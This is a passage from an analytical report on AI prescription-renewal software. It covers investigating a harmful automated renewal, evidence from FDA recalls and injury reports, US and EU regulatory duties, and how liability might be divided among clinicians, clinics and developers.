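Investigators have to determine separately whether the decision was wrong, whether it reached the patient and whether it caused the injury. The renewal in this case was clearly wrong and did reach the patient. Whether it caused her injury is less certain, because she may also have been dehydrated, or may have had enough tablets left from her previous supply that the new bottle made no difference. Investigators should also ask why the pharmacist didn't notice the error, and why nobody tested the software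 when the laboratory changed its format.

The patient should hear what happened, including that software made the decision and what the clinic still doesn't know. The other eight patients need an explanation as well as a phone call about their blood tests. Clinicians need to know which drugs and dates the fault affected and what to check. These details will do more than general reassurance to restore trust where it is deserved.

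Some clinicians will also need support. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians involved in a patient's injury often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from an incident can help them cope, but Lawton and colleagues fear that this will be harder when nobody can explain why the AI made its decision.

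The clinic should write down the conditions for restarting before the vendor announces a fix. For this fault, they might be:

- The vendor reproduces the error with the original data and explains it.
- The corrected software escalates all of 300 test requests with missing or unreadable results.
- Ordinary code, separate from the AI, now blocks any order without a readable result.
- The fixed set of past requests shows no unexpected changes in other decisions.
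- The drugs return at A2 first, with the laboratory's own result on the reviewer's screen.

The 300 requests must all have missing or unreadable results. If 3% of ordinary requests had that problem, only about nine out of 300 would test the fix.

### What recalls and injury reports can show

Clinics would benefit from knowing whether the same fault had hurt patients elsewhere, but existing records are poor at revealing this.

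*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k), which doesn't require prospective testing on people.

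The risk of a first recall was highest in a device's first year. The study's survival figures show that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in that year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. These figures allow for the many AI devices that were new and could only have had early recalls. The 43% could be misleading because it does not.

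The study also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) had a less clear result. It followed 903 devices, of which companies recalled 43. The estimated risk of recall was 39% higher for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the uncertainty range ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the 2025 study.

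Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, or fix a dangerous fault in a routine update. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

Injury reports measure harm more directly but are harder to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a February 2026 Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the system's maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, and two of them allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

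Reports therefore rose from about three a year to about 25. But the reports don't include how many operations went well, so the rate of problems can't be calculated from them. If surgeons also used the device nine times as often, the rate would not have changed. Publicity about AI may have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The two stroke patients are suing, but the same surgeon operated on both, which makes it harder to separate the effects of his decisions from those of the device's guidance. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is "no credible evidence" that the device or its AI caused any injury.

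The reports don't rule out the AI as a cause either. They are a good reason for someone independent to compare the positions TruDi displayed with the patients' scans.

Many reports lack the detail needed for even a first judgement. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. They may have had more users or manufacturers that reported problems more diligently, so these counts don't show that they were the most dangerous. Only two reports concerned deaths, and neither linked the death to the device.

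Babic and colleagues also distinguish between deaths that occur while a device is in use, deaths caused by the device, and deaths caused by its AI. A report can establish that a patient died while the device was in use, and perhaps suggest that the device caused the death, but it will rarely settle whether the AI was the cause.

Reports about medical devices in general are also often late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis in which over 1.2 million reports missed the legal deadline, more than 400,000 of them by several months. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA has quietly let some companies file summaries covering many events, a practice it said it had ended in 2019. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical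 device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, companies wrongly presented 11% of these summaries as reports of a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

Evidence of benefit is equally scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found that only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and that studies of only three measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

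A harmful renewal might never enter these records, because companies have to report to MAUDE only if their software counts as a medical device. ECRI has extended its problem-reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports, so clinics can report problems there whatever the software's legal status.

### Which systems the FDA regulates

US law excludes some decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA relaxed its approach somewhat in January 2026 guidance, saying it would not enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

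An A1 system that shows a physician the potassium result, its date and the guideline might therefore fall outside device regulation. An A3 system can't use this exclusion, because no professional reviews the basis for the order before it goes out. LaRocco and colleagues likewise report that the new guidance places autonomous agents under FDA regulation. A hospital can't assume that exempt software stays exempt when it moves from A1 to A3, even if the code hasn't changed.

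Utah's pilot shows that it is unsettled whether the FDA or the states regulate AI prescription renewal. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, published an argument that AI renewal meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to Deseret News, the FDA has indicated that autonomous prescribing falls outside its scope. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, called it "quite stunning" that such a novel device could enter use without the agency saying anything.

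Aaron's objection is persuasive. The FDA's reluctance protects the company from enforcement for now, but it leaves patients without the evidence and reporting requirements that would apply to a comparable device.

If the renewal service were a device, the manufacturer would have to report any death or serious injury it may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days, or within five working days if the public needed urgent protection. Babic and colleagues explain that manufacturers must also report any malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the five cases of high potassium should be reported too. Federal rules also require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but exempt physicians' offices, which may include the clinics in the example.

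Device rules would also affect how quickly the vendor could change the software. A company needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already accepted a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the company will test them. A hospital should ask whether an update falls within the plan before accepting it.

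The FDA's work on generative AI and on how devices perform in hospitals is at an earlier stage and does not yet create any duties. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that asked for views on topics including monitoring after launch, and it received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency has also contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, but Schabacker gave no timetable and named no hospitals.

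A more radical proposal in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025. The bill's text requires authorisation by both the state and the FDA, although LaRocco and colleagues describe either as sufficient. Utah's waiver of its own rules would therefore not be enough. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

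### European duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. That covers most software used to make treatment decisions. The duties fall on both the developer and the hospital:

- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
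- **Use (Article 26):** the hospital must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- **Post-market monitoring (Article 72):** the developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan.

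Six months of logs would cover the woman's renewal but might not be enough for a lawsuit, so a hospital should keep logs longer. Manufacturers report incidents that injure patients mainly under the EU's existing medical device rules, which give them 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 days for a death.

Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. A hospital that signs a contract now should ask the developer to meet the duties from the start, since the software will probably still be in use when the duties take effect.

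The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it wouldn't by itself forbid an A3 service. National laws on who may prescribe apply separately.

### Who might have to pay

The woman with high potassium could bring a claim against several parties.

| Party | Possible basis for a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Careless review or supervision | At A3, no clinician may have seen the request |
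| Hospital or clinic | An employee's negligence, or its own failure to test and monitor the software | She must prove the employee's fault or a failing in the organisation |
| Developer | A defective product or careless design | Proving a defect in opaque software is slow and expensive |

An insurer may pay on behalf of any of them, depending on the policy.

Lawton and colleagues explain that, in English law, the clinician is usually the easiest person to claim against. An employer can be liable for a clinician's negligence, which ensures that someone can pay, but the court must first find the clinician at fault. The clinician can try to recover money from the developer, but the contract may rule this out. The product liability law in England and Wales dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware.

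The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These changes should make claims against developers easier, although nobody has tested them on a case like this one.

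### How people judge clinicians who reject AI advice

Few cases have reached court, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.

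| AI's advice and physician's response | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

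Physicians were rated about 0.5 to 0.7 points lower when they rejected standard advice than when they accepted it. When the advice was non-standard, their ratings were similar whether they accepted or rejected it. The US results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested the same scenario on 2,000 Americans.

Tacconelli and colleagues call the two non-standard ratings statistically equivalent, but this is less certain for the German physicians. Their uncertainty range includes a difference of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the gap for standard advice. The researchers also excluded 43% of participants, mostly under preset rules for incomplete surveys and failed attention checks. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant thought even the least popular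 decision fairly reasonable.

Radiologists may face a stronger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a mock-juror study in which AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading takes time but may protect the radiologist in court, whether or not it helps find more bleeds.

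Information about the AI's errors can also change verdicts. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, half the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI missed a bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that this share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared scans.

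These findings suggest that a physician who doubts the AI's standard advice may be legally safer following it, which could encourage over-reliance. Hospitals can reduce that pressure by recording the AI's known error rate and making it quick for clinicians to note why they disagree with it. However, hypothetical ratings are a weak guide to real trials, where jurors hear experts and deliberate together. None of these experiments tested an A3 system, where the clinician has nothing to accept or reject.

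### Can clinicians fairly answer for a system they don't control?

Lawton and colleagues call the clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink, the metal part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The clinician absorbs the blame for an AI's recommendation without having had a real say in how the AI reached it. The clinician didn't choose the training data, may not know which patients the system is less accurate for, and can only accept its answer or start again. Lawton and colleagues compare this position to that of drivers whose self-driving cars handed back control less than a second before a crash.

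The argument is strong when a physician has only ten seconds for each renewal, and stronger at A3. It would be unfair to hold a physician at fault for the woman's renewal just because the physician's name was printed on the order.

Others reply that a patient needs someone who remains answerable. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that a doctor who trusted the machine with a suicidal patient would still be at fault, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it". Software also can't visit a patient, notice that she is confused about her tablets or take responsibility for stopping them. Clinicians would have less reason to check the AI if they could always blame it.

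Both sides have a point, because being answerable to a patient is different from being legally liable for every fault. A named physician can be responsible for explaining the error to the woman, arranging her care and suspending the service, without being liable for the vendor's software failing to read a laboratory format. It makes more sense to base liability on what each party controlled. If the physician saw the high potassium result and approved the renewal anyway, she should be liable for that decision. The clinic should be liable for failing to test the software after the laboratory's change, and the developer for treating an unreadable result as normal.

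Lawton and colleagues suggest giving the clinician a more traditional role, for example by having the AI predict the effects of different treatments without recommending one. They think clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for decisions they understand and control. This design works for deciding whether to start insulin, but a renewal service that used it would lose most of its time savings.

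For A3, the insurance scheme they describe may be a better option. Clinicians and developers would share the cost of harm, and a patient could receive compensation without first proving which of them was at fault. However, a careless developer might pay no more than a careful one unless the insurer adjusts premiums for each system's record of errors, which would require reliable incident reports.
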